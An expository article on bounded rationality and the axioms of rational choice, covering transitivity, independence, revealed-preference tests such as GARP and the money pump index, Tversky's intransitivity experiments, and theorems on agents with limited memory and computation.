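# Bounded Rationality and Violations of the Axioms of Rational Choice

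## Axioms of consistent choice and agents with limited models

Rational choice theory studies what it takes for an agent to choose well by its own standards. Most of its theorists don't judge the goals themselves. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) point out in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that nobody can tell whether preferring chocolate to vanilla ice cream is rational without knowing a great deal about the person. Theorists therefore ask whether a person's preferences are consistent with one another. They state the rules of consistency as axioms, which people often violate.

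Bounded rationality is decision making by an agent with limited information, memory, attention or computation. The term also refers to the study of such decisions. These limits are an obvious possible explanation for violations of the axioms of rational choice, but some researchers suspect that an agent with a richer model of the world has more ways to be inconsistent.

### Five axioms

An option is anything an agent might choose, such as a meal or a mutual fund. Some options are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

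| Axiom | Condition | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | A graduate cannot rank a career in law against one in music, and is not indifferent either. |
| Transitivity | An agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. | Tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, cocoa over tea. |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers. | A traveller prefers Rome to Paris, but prefers a coin toss for Paris or nothing to a coin toss for Rome or nothing. |
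| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Adding or removing a third option does not change the choice, or the ratio of choice probabilities, between two others. | A diner picks chicken over fish, hears that there is also beef, and switches to fish. |
| Regularity | Adding an option never raises the probability that the agent chooses an existing one. | 40% of customers buy the mid-priced camera, and 55% do once a dearer one stands beside it. |

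Completeness is the easiest of the axioms to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats it as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and theorists since Robert Aumann in 1962 have worked out which results still hold without it. Having incomplete preferences is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds 100 dollars to the salary, while someone who cannot compare them will still hesitate.

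Transitivity is harder to give up. A utility function assigns each option a number, and the order of numbers is always transitive, so no utility function can represent an agent with cyclic preferences. The axiom applies to preferences that an agent holds at one time. Someone who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may have changed her mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that experimental evidence against transitivity commonly fails to distinguish changed preferences from intransitive ones.

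The warning matters because people often change their answers. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economist John Hey had 53 participants make the same hundred choices between gambles in five separate sessions, and paid them according to the outcome of a chosen gamble. Participants changed an average of 11% of their choices between the first and second sessions, and 9% between the fourth and fifth. Only one participant made identical choices in the last three sessions. Hey did not let participants answer "indifferent", so some of the switches may have been between gambles they liked equally.

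To test whether people's choices are transitive, theorists restate the axiom in probabilities, where p(A,B) is the probability that an agent picks A over B. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, then so is p(A,C). Under strong stochastic transitivity, p(A,C) must in that case also be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

Strong transitivity often fails. Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared a 29% chance of $3 (A), a 5% chance of $17.50 (B) and a 9% chance of $9.70 (C). They collected judgments of strength of preference, which Rieskamp and colleagues converted to choice proportions: 59% for A over B, 72% for B over C, but only 51% for A over C. These proportions satisfy weak transitivity but violate strong transitivity. Mellers and a co-author attribute the violation to how people compare B and C. The probabilities are so similar,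 they argue, that people look mostly at the prizes, and B then seems much better.

Different writers use the name IIA for different conditions. Rieskamp and colleagues use a version from Amos Tversky and Edward Russo that concerns only pairs. If A does better than B against one third option, it also does better against any other. This version is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity and has no logical connection with regularity. The ratio version in the table does imply regularity. If a new option leaves the ratios among the old ones unchanged, all the old probabilities shrink by the same factor, so none can rise. But regularity does not imply the ratio version. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. When the company adds an identical blue bus, she still drives half the time and splits the rest evenly between the two buses. No option has become more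 likely, so regularity holds, but the ratio of car to red bus has changed from 1:1 to 2:1.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how much follows from a few such axioms. They needed completeness, transitivity, independence and a technical condition called continuity: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, for that agent, as B. According to their theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

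EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where L is a lottery that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ.

The proof constructs u by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome x in between, u(x) is the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery with a chance q of the best outcome and 1 − q of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a q exists. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with every outcome replaced by its matching best-or-worst lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

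The agent need not represent u, calculate expectations or want to maximize anything, since u only summarizes preferences that already satisfy the axioms. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, so the theorem provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. An agent with ruinous goals can satisfy every axiom. The theorem also does not establish that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms, so that claim needs a separate argument.

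Independence is where that argument gets hardest. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, confronted expected utility theory with people's answers to hypothetical risky choices. Two of these choices were:

- 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000
- a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000

Many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Mixing each option in the first choice with a 75% chance of nothing produces the second choice. Under independence, this mixing cannot change the preference, so anyone who prefers the 3,000 in one choice must prefer it in the other. Economists call the switch in preference the common ratio effect.

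The algebra is short. Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because the zero point is arbitrary. The first preference means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000),

and the second that

0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000).

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. The contradiction holds for any u, so an ordinary dislike of risk, which economists express through the curvature of u, cannot explain the pattern. It arises because expected utility is linear in probabilities, while people's preferences seem not to be. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report that experimenters have confirmed such nonlinear preferences with both real and hypothetical payoffs.

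Describing the outcomes differently can reconcile the two choices. Suppose that someone who turns down a sure 3,000 and then wins nothing feels foolish, whereas winning nothing in the second choice just feels like bad luck. Winning nothing in the first choice is then a worse outcome, with a utility of −r. The first condition becomes u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000) − 0.2r, and with a large enough r a single utility function fits both choices. The theorem does not determine whether this redescription is legitimate. An analyst can make any choices look consistent by dividing outcomes finely enough, but will find violations that are not there if they merge outcomes that the agent treats as different.

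### Agents with limited models

Expected utility theory also assumes that an agent knows the options and the probabilities and can do the calculations. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed starting instead from what an organism can know and compute.

Simon's model keeps the usual elements of rational choice but loosens each of them. The agent considers only some of the available options. It starts with a very coarse idea of which options lead to which outcomes, and gathers information only where a good outcome seems within reach. It need not rank all outcomes in a single order, because two jobs may differ in salary, climate and prestige, with no common scale for comparing them. It may also replace a full scale of payoffs with two categories, satisfactory and unsatisfactory,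 divided at an "aspiration level", and take the first satisfactory option it finds. This can greatly reduce the search required. Simon tried it on two middle-game positions in chess, where sixteen moves might allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Simon's rule easily produces cycles of preference, though he did not write about them. In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 good enough. Suppose the possible offers are $16,000, $20,000 and $25,000, and two of them arrive, one after the other, on each of three occasions. The seller takes $16,000 if it arrives before $20,000, $20,000 if it arrives before $25,000, and $25,000 if it arrives before $16,000. An observer who records these choices but not the order of arrival will see a violation of transitivity.

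The coarse idea of outcomes that Simon's agent starts with is one case of a more general limitation. An agent's representation consists of the options, possible states of the world and consequences that it distinguishes when it decides. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, separates two ways in which a representation can fall short, and illustrates them with a planner who has to site a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's representation is coarse if he thinks of a tsunami as one single possibility and never divides it into waves from the north, south, east and west, although the direction may well decide which coast is safe. It leaves possibilities out if he fails to foresee a tsunami at all. Outcomes can suffer in both ways too. (Leonard Savage, whose theory Dietrich extends, had already set the "small world" of a particular decision apart from the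 grand world.)

Neither shortcoming breaks an axiom by itself. Dietrich assumes an agent who maximizes expected utility over the possibilities he currently has in mind, and such an agent is consistent until his representation of the problem changes. A change in the problem's wording can change that representation, and the same objective plans may then look different to him. This could produce a framing effect, in which people choose differently because of the order or description of the same options.

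No one can remove some of these limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. Fully checking whether those beliefs are consistent would mean going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Some keep full consistency as an ideal for real agents to approximate, much as physics courses start by ignoring friction. Others lower the standard because they think people have no obligation to do the impossible. Simon thought there were two separate questions: how an organism should behave given its limits, and how one might raise those limits so that it could do better by using a more complete model.

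### Procedures, and three senses of "rational"

Not every agent who breaks an axiom is boundedly rational in an interesting sense. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (2021) calls a model "a bad model" if its agents violate some requirement of rationality and the modeller gives no reasoning procedure behind the violation. He wants a procedure that makes sense and has some relation to what people do. The house seller passes this test because the cycle in his choices follows from a rule that can be stated in one sentence. A formula that overweights certainty to fit the common ratio effect fails unless somebody explains how an agent comes to weigh probabilities that way.

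A stated procedure also makes definite predictions possible, as one of Rubinstein's examples shows. The director of a business school wants to admit only applicants with transitive preferences. He asks each applicant to compare three alternatives in pairs, and the law requires him to publish the conditions for admission. If he publishes transitivity itself, an applicant whose preferences run in a circle can change one answer and get in. But suppose applicants cheat by starting from their honest answers, looking for an "if … then" condition that these answers violate, and reversing only the answer in the "then" part. The director can then add two odd-looking conditions that keep out everyone with circular preferences and let in everyone with transitive ones, though a few of the latter have to tell a white lie. Fully rational applicants would all get in. Rubinstein does not claim that most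 people follow this exact procedure, but he and Jacob Glazer found its two main ingredients in experiments.

Whether a violation counts as a failure depends on what "rational" means. In 2006, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three senses. Psychological rationality, which is also the philosophers' sense, requires that the agent arrived at its belief or action by good reasoning. Economic rationality requires only that the agent's choices are consistent, however the agent reached them. Biological rationality is behaviour that serves an organism's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and leaving descendants. The axioms belong to the economic sense, while Rubinstein's procedures are closer to the psychological one.

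Choices can be rational in the economic sense without being rational in the biological sense, and vice versa. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss an example from Kacelnik and his co-authors in which animals occasionally try a poorer source of food to find out whether conditions have changed. Their choices look intransitive, but the habit benefits them. Conversely, an animal that always preferred the poisonous berry to the wholesome one would satisfy transitivity but soon die.

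There are two rival hypotheses about why agents violate the axioms. One is that they have too little memory, attention and computing power, so they overlook options, lump outcomes together or run out of time. On this view, more of these resources would make their choices more consistent. The other is that agents with richer representations of their choices have more considerations to reconcile, such as context, regret and fairness. This is why the psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued that simpler minds can satisfy the axioms more easily than human ones.

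## How violations are detected and measured

To test either hypothesis, researchers have to count violations, but they cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices. Someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought, and several purchases may reveal preferences that contradict one another.

### A shopper who contradicts herself

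Suppose a shopper buys only apples and rolls and has $10 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $2 and rolls $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 rolls. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and rolls $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 rolls.

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples, 2 rolls (bought on Monday) | $10 | $8 |
| 2 apples, 4 rolls (bought on Tuesday) | $8 | $10 |

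If she always prefers more to less, no single utility function explains both purchases. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket plus one more apple. She turned that down, so she must like Monday's basket at least as much as that larger basket, and therefore more than Tuesday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket plus one more roll, so by the same reasoning she must like Tuesday's basket more than Monday's.

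Contradictions can also involve longer chains of choices. An agent reveals a preference for basket x over basket y if y cost no more than x when the agent bought x, and a strict preference if y cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain in which the agent reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂, for x₂ over x₃ and so on up to xₙ, but also reveals a strict preference for xₙ over x₁.

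In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some continuous and strictly increasing utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP (as stated in Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). Researchers can therefore test for utility maximization without guessing the shape of the utility function. The test assumes that tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next. It does not test the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

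### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who wastes a few cents fails just as one who wastes half her income does. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how severe the failure is. Every budget is multiplied by a number e between 0 and 1, and the CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on each of two baskets, and each time the other basket would have cost $8. Her budget is reduced to 10e dollars. As long as 10e is more than 8, she still reveals a strict preference for each basket over the other. At e = 0.8, the other basket costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret this kind of score as a measure of wasted money, which in her case is up to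 20% of her budget.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a different measure. Imagine a trader with a small stock of apples and rolls. On Monday he sells the shopper her basket for $10 and buys Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices for $8. On Tuesday he sells her that day's basket for $10 and buys Monday's basket for $8. His stock is back where it started and he is $4 richer. The money pump index divides this profit by what the shopper spent:

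MPI = [(10 − 8) + (10 − 8)] / (10 + 10) = 0.2.

The trader is fictional. Without him, the index still measures waste, because the shopper could have had the same two baskets for $16 by buying each on the other day. (Philosophers also use money pumps to argue that agents ought to satisfy the axioms, which is a separate matter.)

Chen and colleagues describe two further indices, and each gives a different number for the same shopper.

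| Index | What it measures | Value for the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | The fraction to which budgets must shrink before the violations vanish | 0.8 |
| Money pump index | The trader's profit from a cycle, as a share of spending | 0.2 |
| Houtman-Maks index | The largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another | 0.5 |
| Minimum cost index | The cost of the cheapest set of revealed preferences to disregard so that no cycle remains, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

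The indices can also disagree about whether a violation is serious. In one version of an example by Echenique and colleagues, a shopper makes a cycle of three purchases, spending 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. At the prices of each of the first two purchases, the next basket in the cycle would have cost the same as the one she bought. At the prices of the third, it would have cost one cent. Any cut in her budgets, however small, breaks the first two links, so her CCEI is 1, as if there were no violation. Yet a trader could take 99 cents of the $1.20 she spends, a money pump index of about 0.83. The indices differ because the CCEI depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. In the supermarket data that Echenique and colleagues analysed, the correlation between the money pump index and 1 − CCEI was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases but only 0.52 for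 cycles of four.

Not every money pump violates GARP. In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) imagine a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. Swapping the dates of the two purchases would have saved her $2, so a trader could profit. But she may want more of these goods during the holidays, whatever they cost. Her choices satisfy GARP because the trader loses $2 in the first round before gaining $4 in the second. GARP is violated only if he can profit without losing money in any round. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most he can extract under this restriction equals the consumer's overspending under whichever well-behaved utility function makes it smallest, so the amount pumped can be interpreted as a measure of waste.

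The indices also have practical and statistical weaknesses. With 26 periods of data there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median of the money pump index are hard to compute for large data sets. Dembo argues that the CCEI, the Houtman-Maks index and one other common measure lack basic properties of statistical robustness and consistency. They measure the distance from the data to the nearest rational data set, and in her view nobody has given a statistical reason to think this distance is meaningful.

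### How often random choices would fail

Passing a GARP test means little unless the test has statistical power, meaning that people who don't maximize utility would often fail it. For example, if income doubles and prices stay the same, the old budget lies entirely inside the new one, and a person who spends everything cannot violate GARP whatever she buys. Economists usually estimate power by computing how often random choices would fail the test, as Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987.

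In the two-day example, a random shopper can buy anything from 0 to 5 apples with her $10 on Monday and spend the rest on rolls. Her choices violate GARP only if she buys more than 3⅓ apples on Monday and more than 3⅓ rolls on Tuesday, the days when each is more expensive. If every division of the money is equally likely, each event has a probability of one third, so she violates GARP one time in nine. Because random choices pass the test so often, two days of consistent shopping are weak evidence of rationality.

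Random choices can also pass tests of transitivity. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs among A, B and C will produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that other random procedures also yield transitive choices with fairly high probability. A small number of cycles therefore does not prove that people have fixed transitive preferences and occasionally make mistakes.

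Experimenters can make a GARP test more powerful by offering many budgets at widely varying prices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues analyse one such experiment, in which only 20 of 154 participants satisfied GARP exactly. When a test is this demanding, the size of the violations is more informative than the number of people who fail.

Random choice is not always a good benchmark, however. Echenique and colleagues used checkout records of the food that 494 American households bought over two years, and found that 396 households violated GARP. When they simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, on average only three or four of the 494 violated it. This does not necessarily mean that the real households were less rational, because random behaviour can look very much like rational behaviour, as Gary Becker pointed out in 1962. Someone who splits her money at random will still,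 on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, because the same money buys less of it. Echenique and colleagues would rather compare real shoppers with a clearly irrational model of behaviour, but they know of no accepted one and observe that there are many ways to be irrational.

### Errors in the data

Low power makes agents look too consistent, but noise can have the opposite effect. For example, Echenique and colleagues knew the supermarkets' shelf prices but not all the coupons available to households, so some of the prices in their data were wrong. They asked whether such errors could explain the violations they had found, which had an average money pump index of about 6% of spending.

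For two purchases, the trader's profit is (p₁ − p₂)·(x₁ − x₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the recorded prices and x₁ and x₂ are the baskets. Each recorded price is the sum of a true price q and a random error ε. If the household chose rationally at the true prices, and an extra dollar was worth the same to it on both dates, then (q₁ − q₂)·(x₁ − x₂) cannot be positive. Any profit must then come from the errors, and it cannot exceed (ε₁ − ε₂)·(x₁ − x₂). A statistician with an estimate of the size of the errors can calculate how often they would produce a profit of a given size.

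Echenique and colleagues used the standard deviation of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, as their estimate of the error in prices. With errors of that size, no violation was large enough to reject rationality at the 5% level. This is weaker evidence for rational shopping than it seems, because the test uses an upper bound on the effect of errors and so rejects too rarely. Even so, the test rejected rationality in about 5% of cases only when they assumed errors one fifth as large.

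### Tversky's gambles

People are themselves a source of noise because they often change their answers. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, they typically reverse about a quarter of their choices between gambles with similar expected values but different risks.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for cycles that were too regular to come from such wavering. He used five gambles:

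| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, but to go by the chance of winning when the difference was large. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It can be a sensible shortcut when information is unreliable. For instance, an employer who cares most about intelligence might treat two applicants whose IQ scores differ by less than three points as equally bright and hire the more experienced one.

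Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. In an interview with Tversky, one student described the rule almost exactly but did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

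These cycles seem to come from discarding information. But Tversky also proved that an agent who uses all the information can have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone rates three jobs from 1 to 3 on pay, location and colleagues:

| Job | Pay | Location | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A job seeker compares jobs two at a time, feature by feature, and gives large differences more than proportional weight, so a lead of 2 points counts as 4 and a lead of 1 point counts as 1. Job A beats B because its lead on colleagues counts as 4, while B's leads on pay and location count as 1 each. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A, so her choices are intransitive. Tversky's theorem shows that, with three or more features, any rule that adds up comparisons in this way guarantees transitivity only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

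### Wavering between transitive orders

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that Tversky's data show intransitive preferences. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. She always picks the place closer to the room where she has just taught, so her order of preference is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools her choices across days.

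Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether some random mixture of transitive orders could have produced an agent's choices. The mixture may contain any orders in any proportions, but it still restricts the probabilities. Whenever the agent ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C. The first two rankings must hold together at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1 of the time, so

p(A,C) ≥ p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1.

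Statisticians call this a triangle inequality. For up to five options, choices between pairs fit a mixture of complete rankings exactly when every such inequality holds. A second adviser in their example shows that neither test implies the other:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of transitive orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | Violated | Satisfied |
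| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | Satisfied | Violated |

The second adviser would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, however his preferences varied from day to day.

The new test removes most of the violations in Tversky's data. His first participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. A mixture of transitive orders would therefore require him to choose a over e at least 30% of the time, but he did so in only 15% of trials. His choices also violate five other inequalities by small margins, and chance could easily explain all six violations together (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight participants departs significantly from a mixture, even though Tversky had selected them for their apparent intransitivity. In 1985 the psychologists Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky's original analysis had used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one of his violations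 of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusions, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of transitive orders.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose among updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. Only one student violated the mixture model significantly, and did so in the first two sets. To estimate the test's power, the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 randomly selected sets of probabilities that no mixture of transitive orders can produce. The test rejected the model in 76.6% of cases.

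The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences is therefore weak, but the new test does not establish that preferences are transitive. Someone could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and have the reverse preferences the other half. She would choose each option 50% of the time in every pair and satisfy all the triangle inequalities, yet her preferences would never be transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data as well. They prefer their own model because it is simple and rules out most possible patterns of choice.

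Michael Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions how the mixture model explains variability in people's choices. The model assumes that people draw a new preference order from the mixture at every choice. An alternative is to assume that people keep the same preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes answer wrongly. Researchers can then ask each question twice within a block, use the reversals to estimate the error rate, and look for genuine cycles in whole patterns of answers.

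### What counts as the same option

Every test so far assumes that the researcher knows when an agent has faced the same option twice. Economists who study purchases have to group thousands of products into a few categories, and grouping can create violations that the original purchases do not contain. They also have to decide whether ice cream in July is the same good as ice cream in January. Echenique and colleagues found no sign that ice cream purchases conflicted more between summer and winter than between other seasons. The average money pump was 1.5% for summer against winter and 2.2% for winter against spring.

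The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that choice data alone cannot show whether someone has violated an axiom. Suppose a polite guest likes cake but will not take the largest slice. Offered a small and a medium slice, he takes the small one. When his host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the violation disappears if the description of each option includes whether it is the largest slice. Both choices then fit a single ranking, in which he prefers a medium slice that is not the largest to a small slice, and a small slice to a medium slice that is the largest.

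A menu can also convey information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something about his host from the extra option. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the person's aims, values or social norms.

Redescribing the options makes the guest's choices consistent with the axioms, as it did for people who show the common ratio effect, but without a limit it can do the same for any choices. Suppose an analyst labels every option with the menu it comes from, so that "fish when there is also chicken" differs from "fish when there is also chicken and beef". No option then appears on two menus, so no choice can violate IIA. Cycles disappear too, because the coffee chosen over cocoa is now a different option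 from the coffee that lost to tea. The axioms then permit every possible pattern of behaviour.

To limit how finely outcomes can be distinguished, the philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when offered only home or the mountains, he chooses the mountains because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can avoid intransitivity by distinguishing staying at home after turning down the mountains from simply staying at home. Under Broome's rule, these are different outcomes only if it is rational to care about that difference. Otherwise, his preferences are cyclic.

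Broome's rule gives the axioms content again, but someone must decide which preferences are rational before applying them. The axioms are then no longer a purely formal test of consistency that can be applied without restricting people's goals. Philosophers who agree with David Hume that reason places no limits on what people may want cannot accept such a decision. Experimenters also cannot offer Maurice a direct choice between staying at home having turned down the mountains and staying at home without having had the offer, so they cannot learn from his choices which he prefers.

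The rule still helps distinguish the polite guest from Tversky's participants. The guest can give a reason for treating the medium slice differently on the two occasions, and he would stand by it. In Tversky's second experiment, students chose between college applicants, and afterwards Tversky showed one student the cycles in his choices. The student did not claim that the applicants had become different options when their rivals changed. He said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but he thought the semiorder was a reasonable way to choose when Tversky explained it to him.

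## Theorems about agents with limited memory and computation

The students in Tversky's experiment used a shortcut that saved them some thinking but led them to make cyclic choices. Mathematicians can work out whether saving effort must lead to violations of the axioms, but only after someone defines effort. Theorists have measured effort as memory and as computing time, and the two measures give different results.

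### Choosing from a list with little memory

In 1981 an internal study at American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their computer screen 53% of the time, and some flight on the first screen almost 92% of the time. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, asks how much memory an agent needs to avoid being swayed by the order of a list.

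Salant models the agent as an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The agent reads a list of options one at a time, and its state is its only memory of the options it has already read. After each option, it either stops and chooses, or moves to a state (possibly the same one) and reads the next option. It must choose by the end of the list. The complexity of a choice rule is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to follow it.

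Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option needs only one state. Suppose a town's only hotels are Alder, Birch and Cedar, which guests rate 6, 8 and 9. A traveller takes the first hotel on her list rated above 7, or the last one if none is.

| Order of the list | The traveller takes | The best hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | Birch | Cedar |
| Alder, Cedar, Birch | Cedar | Cedar |
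| Birch, Alder, Cedar | Birch | Cedar |
| Cedar, Birch, Alder | Cedar | Cedar |

To find the best hotel every time, she would need two states, one for when she has seen nothing better than Alder and one for when she has seen Birch. She needs no state for Cedar because she can stop as soon as she sees it. In general, maximizing utility over n possible options takes n − 1 states. Salant proves that any rule with fewer states has a framing effect, meaning that for at least one pair of options, reversing their order changes the choice.

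The proof is short. Suppose that order never affects the agent's choice between two options.

1. The agent can stop immediately after at most one option. If it stopped after either x or y, it would choose x from the list (x, y) and y from the list (y, x).
2. No two other options can lead it to the same state. Suppose a and b did, and the agent chooses a from the list (a, b). In that state, reading b makes it choose a. But the list (b, b) leads it to the same state, so it would again choose a, which is not on the list.

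Every option except at most one therefore needs its own state, which makes at least n − 1.

The theorem assumes that options arrive one by one, that a list can repeat an option and that memory is the only resource the agent tries to conserve. The agent's choices can depend on the order of the options, whereas all the axioms assume that choice depends only on which options are available. An observer who never changes the order may not notice this. If the hotels always appear as Alder, Birch, Cedar, with one or another sometimes missing, the traveller's choices fit a transitive ranking of Birch, then Cedar, then Alder.

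Salant's theorem also implies that rules that ignore order but that no preference ranking can explain always need more states than utility maximization. Sen's polite guest, who leaves the largest slice of cake, has to remember both the largest and the second largest slice he has seen. In an older example, a diner's ranking of the dishes depends on whether frog legs are on the menu, so he has to remember the best dish so far and whether he has seen frog legs. Both violate IIA, and a shortage of memory cannot be the reason, since maximizing utility would take less memory. This supports the hypothesis that agents with richer representations find consistency harder.

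Low-memory rules can also violate IIA, but in a way that depends on order. Salant works out the best rule for an agent with a limited number of states when the options come from a random process that may end after any item. Under this rule, the agent remembers only a few key options, takes anything above a threshold, and raises the threshold when it sees a better key option. Suppose a traveller has two states and one key hotel, rated 6. Her threshold is 7 before she sees that hotel and 8 afterwards. She takes the first hotel from a list of two rated 7.5 and 6.5, in that order. If the key hotel is added at the top, she passes over the 7.5 and ends up with the 6.5, the last on the list. If it is added second instead, she still takes the 7.5.

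Agents of this kind usually favour options near the start of a list, but may take a mediocre one because it comes last. They may also pass over options that are somewhat better than a default. Psychologists have observed all these patterns and often call them biases, but here they result from making the best use of a small memory. The travel agents' behaviour fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because people who find reading tedious would also favour the first flight. Salant acknowledges that his measure leaves out the effort of searching for the next option.

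### Limited computing time

Eight bits are enough to remember one flight out of 200, so a limit on states matters little to anyone using a computer. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) models the agent as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, with unlimited memory. The agent's choices are "tractable" if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, the length of the problem's description. Running times of n² and n³ qualify, but 2ⁿ does not.

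Problems with many connected decisions can exceed this limit. For example, a host might have to make 40 either-or choices about a dinner, such as fish or meat and red or white wine. Each guest names two wishes and is content if at least one comes true. A lottery will pick one guest at random, and the host wins a prize if that guest is content. He has about 1.1 trillion possible dinners to compare.

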